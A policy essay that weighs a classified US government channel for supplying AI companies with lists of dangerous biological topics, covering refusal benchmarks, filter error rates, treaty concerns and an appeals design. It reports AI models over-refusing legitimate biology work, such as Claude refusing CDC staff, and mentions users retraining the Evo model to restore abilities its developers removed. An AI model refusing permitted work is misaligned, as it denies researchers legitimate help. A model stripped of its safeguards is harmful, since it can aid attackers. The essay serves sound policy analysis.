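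The bigger difficulty is that the researchers chose the cut-offs of 6 and 8 themselves. This was reasonable, since nobody had given them official ones, but they are using their own numbers where Homeland Security had wanted government thresholds. A developer could choose a cut-off of 9 instead without contradicting any official standard.

Other test builders rely on public material too. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) draws its eight categories of biological risk from sources such as the Biological Weapons Convention, the EU's AI Act and American executive orders. Laws and treaties are a reasonable guide to which activities are forbidden, but they rarely specify the technical details that make those activities possible. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, recommends basing threat scenarios partly on past attempts at bioterrorism. These attempts are more informative, but there have been few, and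 the attackers did not have AI.

### A private list of dangerous topics

The closest public counterpart to the NNSA's list comes from SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation that helped to develop *ABC-Bench*. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio gave AI companies lists of dangerous biological topics, which directly informed the design of several leading models. The companies used the lists to remove documents from the models' training data. They could also use the lists to filter conversations, though there is no public evidence that any company has done so.

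SecureBio's tests have become something of an industry standard. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited them in documents about their models or their handling of risk. Several of the tests are private, so developers cannot train a model on the answers. SecureBio sells licences for its tests to the companies whose models it assesses, so it has an interest in staying on good terms with them.

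SecureBio also has a contract with CAISI for biological research and development, and is part of another contract to supply tests to the European Union's AI Office. Mueller and Donoughe do not describe the CAISI work in detail. Officials might give SecureBio information under the CAISI contract that improves its lists, but the only known help is the biological expertise that SecureBio, a private group, supplies to the government.

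Groups outside government are also developing standards for these tests. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and Concordia AI have started a working group on biological tests that includes experts from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States.

BioTIER, one of SecureBio's private tests, checks whether a model answers benign prompts and refuses high-risk ones. It also includes dual-use prompts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's model responded correctly to 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

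OpenAI's safeguards may have missed the remaining third by mistake. But OpenAI may also consider some of those prompts acceptable, especially since only a limited group of trusted organisations could use the model at the time. SecureBio decided which prompts were high-risk, but the safeguards enforce rules that OpenAI wrote. If government experts labelled the same prompts, OpenAI could see which of its answers were mistakes and which reflected a disagreement with SecureBio.

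## Whether to build a classified channel for biology, and how

The United States should probably build a classified channel for biology, a standing arrangement in which officials use secret knowledge of biological threats to help AI companies decide what to block. But it should be much smaller than the nuclear channel. Far more people ask chatbots about biology than about nuclear weapons, scientists have already published much of the dangerous knowledge, and other countries could mistake secret work on biological threats for a weapons programme.

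The argument for a channel has three premises:

- Governments know things about biological threats that companies do not.
- Companies already decide what to block without that knowledge, and they make mistakes in both directions.
- Officials can turn what they know into a list that is safe to share.

Even if all of these are true, the benefits have to outweigh the leaks, blocked research and suspicion abroad that a channel might cause.

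### What governments know that biologists do not

*Response to DOE RFI* (Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero, 2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's advice to the Energy Department, makes the case for using government knowledge. It points out that a non-expert can't easily tell whether a model's instructions for acquiring and spreading a biological weapon are accurate, because much of that information is classified and few people are able to judge it.

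Some of the classified knowledge presumably comes from America's biological weapons programme, which ended in 1969. The programme employed about 4,500 people during the Second World War, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. A weapons programme has to learn how to produce an agent in quantity and spread it, which university biologists have little reason to study. Intelligence agencies have also had decades to find out where foreign programmes and terrorist groups went wrong.

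The American biological weapons programme closed before scientists learned to move genes between organisms, so its records contain little about engineering a virus. Most experts on that subject work in universities and companies and publish their findings. In 2017 two Canadian scientists who wanted to improve vaccines and cancer treatments recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000 from DNA fragments ordered by mail. If an American team had done the same work with private money, officials could not have classified it merely because it was dangerous, since biology has no counterpart to Restricted Data.

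The main secret in biology may therefore be which parts of the published science would work in a weapon. Kevin Esvelt, a professor at MIT, told Congress in 2022 that the situation was as if anyone could order weapons-grade plutonium by mail and thousands of engineers could assemble a bomb, but "no one knows exactly which design would work". If Esvelt is right, the most useful information an official could give a company is which parts would work, but officials should also be least willing to put that information on a list.

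The comparison also suggests that a filter could do more good in biology. Even with all the necessary knowledge, a bomb-maker would still need plutonium, which is hard to obtain, whereas much of what a biological attacker needs is ordinary laboratory equipment. Knowledge alone is still not enough. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent millions of dollars trying to use anthrax and botulinum toxin as weapons and failed, though CSIS notes that the cult completed many of the steps with fewer than two dozen technical members.

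### Mistakes in both directions

There is reasonable evidence that companies' filters miss dangerous requests. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not refuse a third of SecureBio's high-risk prompts, though OpenAI may have meant to allow some of those.

The evidence of excessive blocking is thinner. The best example is Claude's refusal of some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, published by SecureBio in August 2026, also reports that some newer models score lower on SecureBio's biology tests than older models from the same family, because developers have trained the newer ones to refuse risky tasks. The tests are meant to measure risky abilities, so many of those refusals may be correct.

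Secret knowledge would not fix most of these mistakes. Private biologists wrote the prompts that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse, so OpenAI could learn about these failures without the government's help. A company's own biologists can also recognise most cases of excessive blocking. Officials would help most with dangers that neither the company nor groups like SecureBio have thought of, and nobody outside government can tell how many there are.

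Officials could in principle also help a company loosen its filter. If they knew that a feared technique had failed every time someone tried it, they could tell the company, which could then stop blocking questions about it. But attackers would then learn to avoid that technique. Officials will usually find it safer to add a blocked topic than to remove one, so without pressure to loosen the filter, it would become stricter every year.

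### Turning secrets into a shareable list

The law makes sharing easier for biology than it was for nuclear weapons. Officials who hold classified information about a biological threat can write a less sensitive version without worrying that some of it was "born secret". It is less clear whether companies would learn anything new from that version.

Hanke and colleagues have published a definition of "highly sensitive biological data" that is a good starting point. The data must concern a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or that someone could modify to do so. It must also relate to a worrying function, such as how easily the disease spreads, how it evades immunity or treatment, or how to get a dangerous DNA order past screening. They wrote the definition for training data, but a company could also apply it to conversations.

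If officials wrote a list at about that level of generality, it would add little to what is public. A much more specific list could point to the methods that work. Officials can pad a list with harmless material for nuclear weapons, but doing so is much more disruptive in biology because so many people ask about the harmless material.

### How narrow the list has to be

Suppose that of 10 million conversations with a chatbot, 1,000 are about nuclear topics and 200,000 are about biology. These figures are invented, but a large gap is realistic because biology includes medicine, farming, food and schoolwork. Nearly all of these conversations are legitimate, so a filter that wrongly stops 1% of legitimate conversations would stop about 10 on nuclear topics and 2,000 on biology.

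| | Nuclear list | Broad biology list | Narrow biology list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations on the listed topics | 1,000 | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate conversations stopped at a 1% false-positive rate | 10 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Rate that would stop only 10 | 1% | 0.005% | 1% |
| Benign test prompts needed, with no errors, to rule out a higher rate | About 300 | About 60,000 | About 300 |

A company could bring the 2,000 down to 10 by making its filter 200 times more accurate. To be confident that it had succeeded, it would need to run the filter on about 60,000 benign test prompts without an error. Or it could keep its current accuracy and narrow the list until it covered only one biological conversation in 200. The second approach is far more realistic, provided the filter almost never flags conversations on unlisted topics.

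The list would therefore have to leave out 99.5% of what people ask about biology, so it can't be a list of organisms. CSIS counts 63 agents and toxins under the strictest federal regulation, and about 150 when it includes those under export controls. Anthrax is among them, and farmers, historians and people worried about a rash all have reason to ask about it. CSIS, writing about companies that make DNA to order, also warns that a list of names will miss any new organism that AI helps someone design. It suggests judging sequences partly by what they do, and a filter should likewise look for dangerous functions.

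Even the Johns Hopkins conditions are too broad on their own. A student's question about why flu vaccines need updating every year meets both conditions, because it is about how a virus that has caused pandemics escapes immunity. A further condition is needed, that the user is trying to bring about the dangerous change and not just understand it, though this will often be hard to determine with a filter.

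A narrow list also concentrates the filter's mistakes on a few people. If the filter wrongly stopped 1% of conversations on the listed topics, a vaccine researcher who had 200 such conversations a year would have an 87% chance of being stopped at least once. The public would hardly notice the filter, but some of the scientists best able to defend against an attack would run into it regularly and would need a quick way to get mistakes corrected.

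Finally, a narrow list reveals more if it is stolen, because a list of only 30 topics shows what officials worry about most. The best protection is to include only topics that a biologist without a clearance could justify from published work. Officials could still use classified knowledge to suggest and rank topics, but the list would give only public reasons for including them.

### The treaty problem

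The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, and the United States, Russia and China belong to it. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no protective or peaceful justification. They also promise not to develop weapons or equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes.

The convention's limits on biological agents depend largely on purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb. The text does not expressly ban research, and it predates any worry about computer models. It does not prevent an official from writing a list of dangerous topics or a company from using one. Article IV requires members to take measures to prevent anyone on their territory from making biological weapons, and a chatbot filter arguably helps them meet that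 obligation.

Other countries cannot see the purpose of a secret project. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running an enormous weapons programme. American secrecy has caused suspicion too. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials called both projects defensive, and the factory made only harmless microbes. But some arms control experts thought the bomb broke the convention, because the exception for protective purposes covers agents but not the devices that deliver them.

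Openness does not prevent every accusation. In 2022 Russia claimed that the United States was supporting weapons work in Ukrainian public health laboratories, whose existence was no secret, and asked the UN Security Council to investigate, but the council declined. A classified programme in which officials asked AI models how to start an epidemic would be much easier to accuse of weapons work.

The Biden administration had this problem in mind when it asked for safeguards against misunderstanding in its 2024 memorandum, which covered simulations and tests of models. How serious the problem is depends on what officials do.

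| Activity | What it produces | How it might look from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a list of worrying topics | A short document | Like ordinary prevention |
| Labelling invented conversations | Marked examples of questions | Like ordinary prevention, if the examples contain no answers |
| Asking a public model for help with a weapon | Answers, some of which may be useful | Ambiguous |
| Training a model on secret weapons data and removing its refusals | A tool that a weapons programme would want | Suspicious |
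| Making and testing what a model designs | Dangerous agents, or proven methods for making them | Like weapons development |

A channel needs only the first two activities, so the treaty is a much weaker objection to a list than to classified testing. Writing the list would draw on knowledge the government already has and would not require a model to produce anything new.

Officials who do test models should follow the advice of Hanke and colleagues, who oppose any laboratory work to confirm that a model has pandemic-level abilities. They suggest safe substitutes, such as checking whether a model's designs make a harmless microbe spread more easily. Such substitutes make an accident less dangerous but may still alarm a foreign government, because a method that works on a harmless microbe might also work on a harmful one.

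Several other safeguards would help:

- The United States could announce the programme's existence, purpose and budget, and keep only its contents secret. Members of the convention are already supposed to exchange yearly declarations about their biological defence programmes, so it could describe the channel there.
- Lawyers from outside the programme could review each new kind of test before it starts.
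- Written rules could forbid staff to search for new agents, or to keep a model's dangerous answers after scoring them.
- A civilian agency could lead the work, with experts from other countries reviewing the rules.

A government that wanted to make an accusation still could, but these measures would give everyone else a reason to doubt it and would set clear limits for the officials involved.

The convention also encourages members to share biological knowledge for peaceful purposes. A secret American list would be hard to reconcile with that if it denied a scientist in Kenya help with a vaccine while an American colleague got the same help. Any system that gives trusted biologists more access should therefore be open to foreign biologists.

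### What others propose

Most current proposals would give the government or independent experts a larger role in biological safeguards without passing secrets to companies. SecureBio expects dangerous biological ability to appear along a spectrum, because an attacker still has to get materials and carry out the work. It wants the government to require independent biological testing of any model it buys or uses, and to offer legal protection to developers that submit their models and fix the problems found. It also wants standard tests and a national system that keeps advanced biological abilities away from unverified users by default.

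Verified access is probably the most valuable of these ideas, because it reduces both kinds of mistake. A company can be strict with strangers if a known vaccine laboratory can still get its work done. SecureBio leaves open who should decide that a model has become too dangerous, one question government threat experts could help answer.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security would put pandemics first. In its commentary on the AI Action Plan, it argues that nobody can test a model for every harmful biological ability, and that running dozens of expensive tests would be hard to sustain and could draw attention to lesser dangers. It recommends that officials choose the outcomes they most want to prevent, work out which abilities could lead to them, and test for those. The traffic figures support drawing up a list in the same way.

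Putting pandemics first fits less well with what governments know. The old American programme concentrated on diseases such as anthrax that rarely spread between people, and university scientists may know more than officials do about the subjects the channel would cover. Aum Shinrikyo also chose agents that don't cause pandemics, anthrax and botulinum toxin. Pandemics still seem the right priority, because one could kill far more people than an anthrax attack. Companies could handle the other weapons with their own rules, and government testers could tell them about gaps.

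Private auditors are another option. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends that the government define the safety outcomes it wants and license technical auditors to enforce them. For example, officials might require that a model refuse 99% of high-risk requests and leave the auditors to check. Auditors with clearances could keep some test cases secret from the company. But licensing only works if there are qualified auditors. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that a similar plan from OpenAI relies on certified assessors and test methods that do not yet exist.

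*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an anonymous proposal published in November, would give the government more power. Standards officials, national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would set common hazard levels for AI models and publish them within six months. Like laboratory biosafety levels, each level would require stronger safeguards than the one below it. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and check that safeguards matched each model's hazard level.

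Unlike the secret cyber threshold, published levels would be open to criticism. But like the companies' own thresholds, they would determine only how strong a filter should be, not which questions it should stop. An examiner with a clearance could do more for the filter by reading a company's rules and suggesting that its biologists look again at a particular paragraph. That would be quick and leave no list to steal, but nobody could later check whether the advice had been good.

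Others want the government to have the final say on safety in general. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), a campaign group, joined organisations including Consumer Reports in asking the Senate to let the government set binding standards. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, partly because government expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for judging them. Microsoft would have to submit to these tests itself, and its reasoning is close to the first premise of the argument for a channel.

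### The case against government lines

A government can set limits badly, and secrecy makes its mistakes harder to find. In *The Many Open Questions*, for example, Conner (2026) calls the unpublished framework for cyber tests a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A biology rule that stopped such sharing could end the British tests of companies' safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists objects more generally to accepting high-stakes AI results on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can check.

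Officials may also act too abruptly once they have the power. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) points to the 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Biologists who depended on a model for experiments would have little protection if officials made a similar decision about a biological list.

The Belfer Center supports regulation but warns that too much could slow medical research and cause the United States to lose its lead. CSIS reports Vice President Vance's argument that large technology companies may welcome rules because small competitors can't afford to follow them. A restricted list could also favor large companies if only they had the secure storage and vetted staff to receive it.

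The objection I find hardest to answer is that a secret list companies had to obey would let officials decide, without public argument, which scientific questions people may ask a chatbot. This objection would apply even to a competent government.

For this reason, the biological list should be advisory. Officials would explain the list as fully as they could, the company would decide whether to follow it, and both would record any disagreement. A careless company could ignore the advice. Congress could reduce this risk by setting public requirements for how well safeguards must work, with the list as one way to meet them.

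### A workable design

CAISI should lead, because it is civilian, already works with the large developers and can call on the experts in TRAINS. The Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies would supply information about threats, and a national laboratory could provide the secure building. The Health Department would look even more peaceful to other countries, but it works less closely with AI companies. The NNSA has the most experience writing such a list, but if a nuclear weapons agency led secret work on biology, it would invite the suspicion that the treaty safeguards are meant to prevent.

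CAISI would need money and qualified staff. CSIS warned in 2025 that the administration's proposed budget cuts threatened CAISI's work, and the Johns Hopkins centre wants agencies to recruit people who understand both AI and biology. A panel of three specialists in biological threats and three practising biologists with clearances might be enough to start with. The biologists should have an equal vote on every topic because they know what ordinary research looks like.

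The panel's material would have three layers.

| Layer | What it contains | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Broad functions, such as changing a virus so that it spreads more easily between people | Anyone |
| Controlled but unclassified | About 30 signs that a user is trying to carry out such a change, ranked by urgency | Safeguards staff at approved companies |
| Classified | The reasons for the ranking, intelligence about attackers, and hidden test cases | Cleared officials, in a government facility |

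Small developers could build a basic filter from the public layer alone. The controlled layer should describe what a user is trying to do and how far they have got, but never name a method that works or identify the step where past attackers failed. It should cover what AI agents do as well as what people type, because chatbots can now operate specialised biological models that design proteins or DNA.

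Before releasing the controlled layer, the panel should test, inside the classified facility, what secrets a capable AI model can infer from it. The 2024 memorandum warned that AI systems had already extracted hidden information from redacted and anonymised data, so a human reviewer alone might miss what a thief with a good model would find.

Biologists without clearances can write and label the benign test prompts, which make up most of the work. Three cleared experts would separately label about 300 difficult cases. At five minutes a case, this would take them 75 hours in total. Since danger in biology rises by degrees, they should choose from three labels: answer anyone, answer only verified users, or answer nobody. The company should treat any case they disagree on as suitable only for verified users. The share of cases on which they disagree would also be useful, because a filter cannot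 reliably classify cases that experts label differently.

If a biological safeguard stopped a biologist's conversation, the biologist would see that it had and could ask for a review. One of the company's own biologists would answer within two working days. If the reviewer upheld the block, a verified user could appeal to the panel, which would have to reply within a month but could withhold classified reasons. The user would choose whether to share the conversation, so no private chats would reach the government without permission. Each person would have a limited number of appeals, so that nobody could use the answers to work out what the safeguard blocks.

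Researchers should be able to get verified without working for a famous institution. A doctoral student in Nairobi or a scientist at a three-person company should be able to qualify through a supervisor, a professional body or a record of published work. Verified users could still misuse their access, so the AI company would keep monitoring them and would still block the most dangerous requests for everyone.

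The panel should review and update the whole list every six months, and make changes within days if a new model or published discovery creates an urgent danger. Each topic should expire after 18 months unless the panel votes to keep it. Otherwise, the panel would tend to add topics without ever removing them, and might not notice when a once-alarming technique had become routine.

If this is too much to begin with, CAISI could use its existing contract with SecureBio to have cleared experts review SecureBio's current lists. The experts could suggest additions that SecureBio's biologists could justify from public sources. This could start within weeks, and companies would receive better lists through a group they already work with. But a private organisation with commercial ties to those companies would then decide how to use the government's advice.

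The design would not help with models that people download. CSIS describes how users of Evo, a model that designs DNA, restored dangerous abilities by training it on viral data its developers had deliberately left out. The design would also miss someone who divided a project among several chatbots, just as a buyer can split a dangerous DNA order among several suppliers. The Johns Hopkins centre wants an independent body to collect reports of suspicious DNA orders. A similar database of people's conversations would be much more intrusive, so AI companies should share descriptions of suspicious patterns but not the conversations.

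CAISI should publish annual figures, including the number of appeals, the share that succeeded, and the number of topics the panel added and removed. If verified biologists won more than half of their appeals, the list would be too broad or the filter too crude. If the panel never removed a topic, the expiry rule would have no practical effect. A year without appeals might mean that the filter was excellent, or that biologists had given up and moved to a model with no safeguards, so CAISI should also survey them.

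The most important test is whether the secrets improve detection. A company could build one filter from the public layer and another from the public and restricted layers together, and officials could run both on 300 hidden cases in the classified facility. A rise in the detection rate from 80% to 90% would be too large to put down to chance, but a rise from 80% to 82% could easily be luck. If the restricted list made no clear difference in two successive rounds, CAISI should close the channel and put its effort into the public list.
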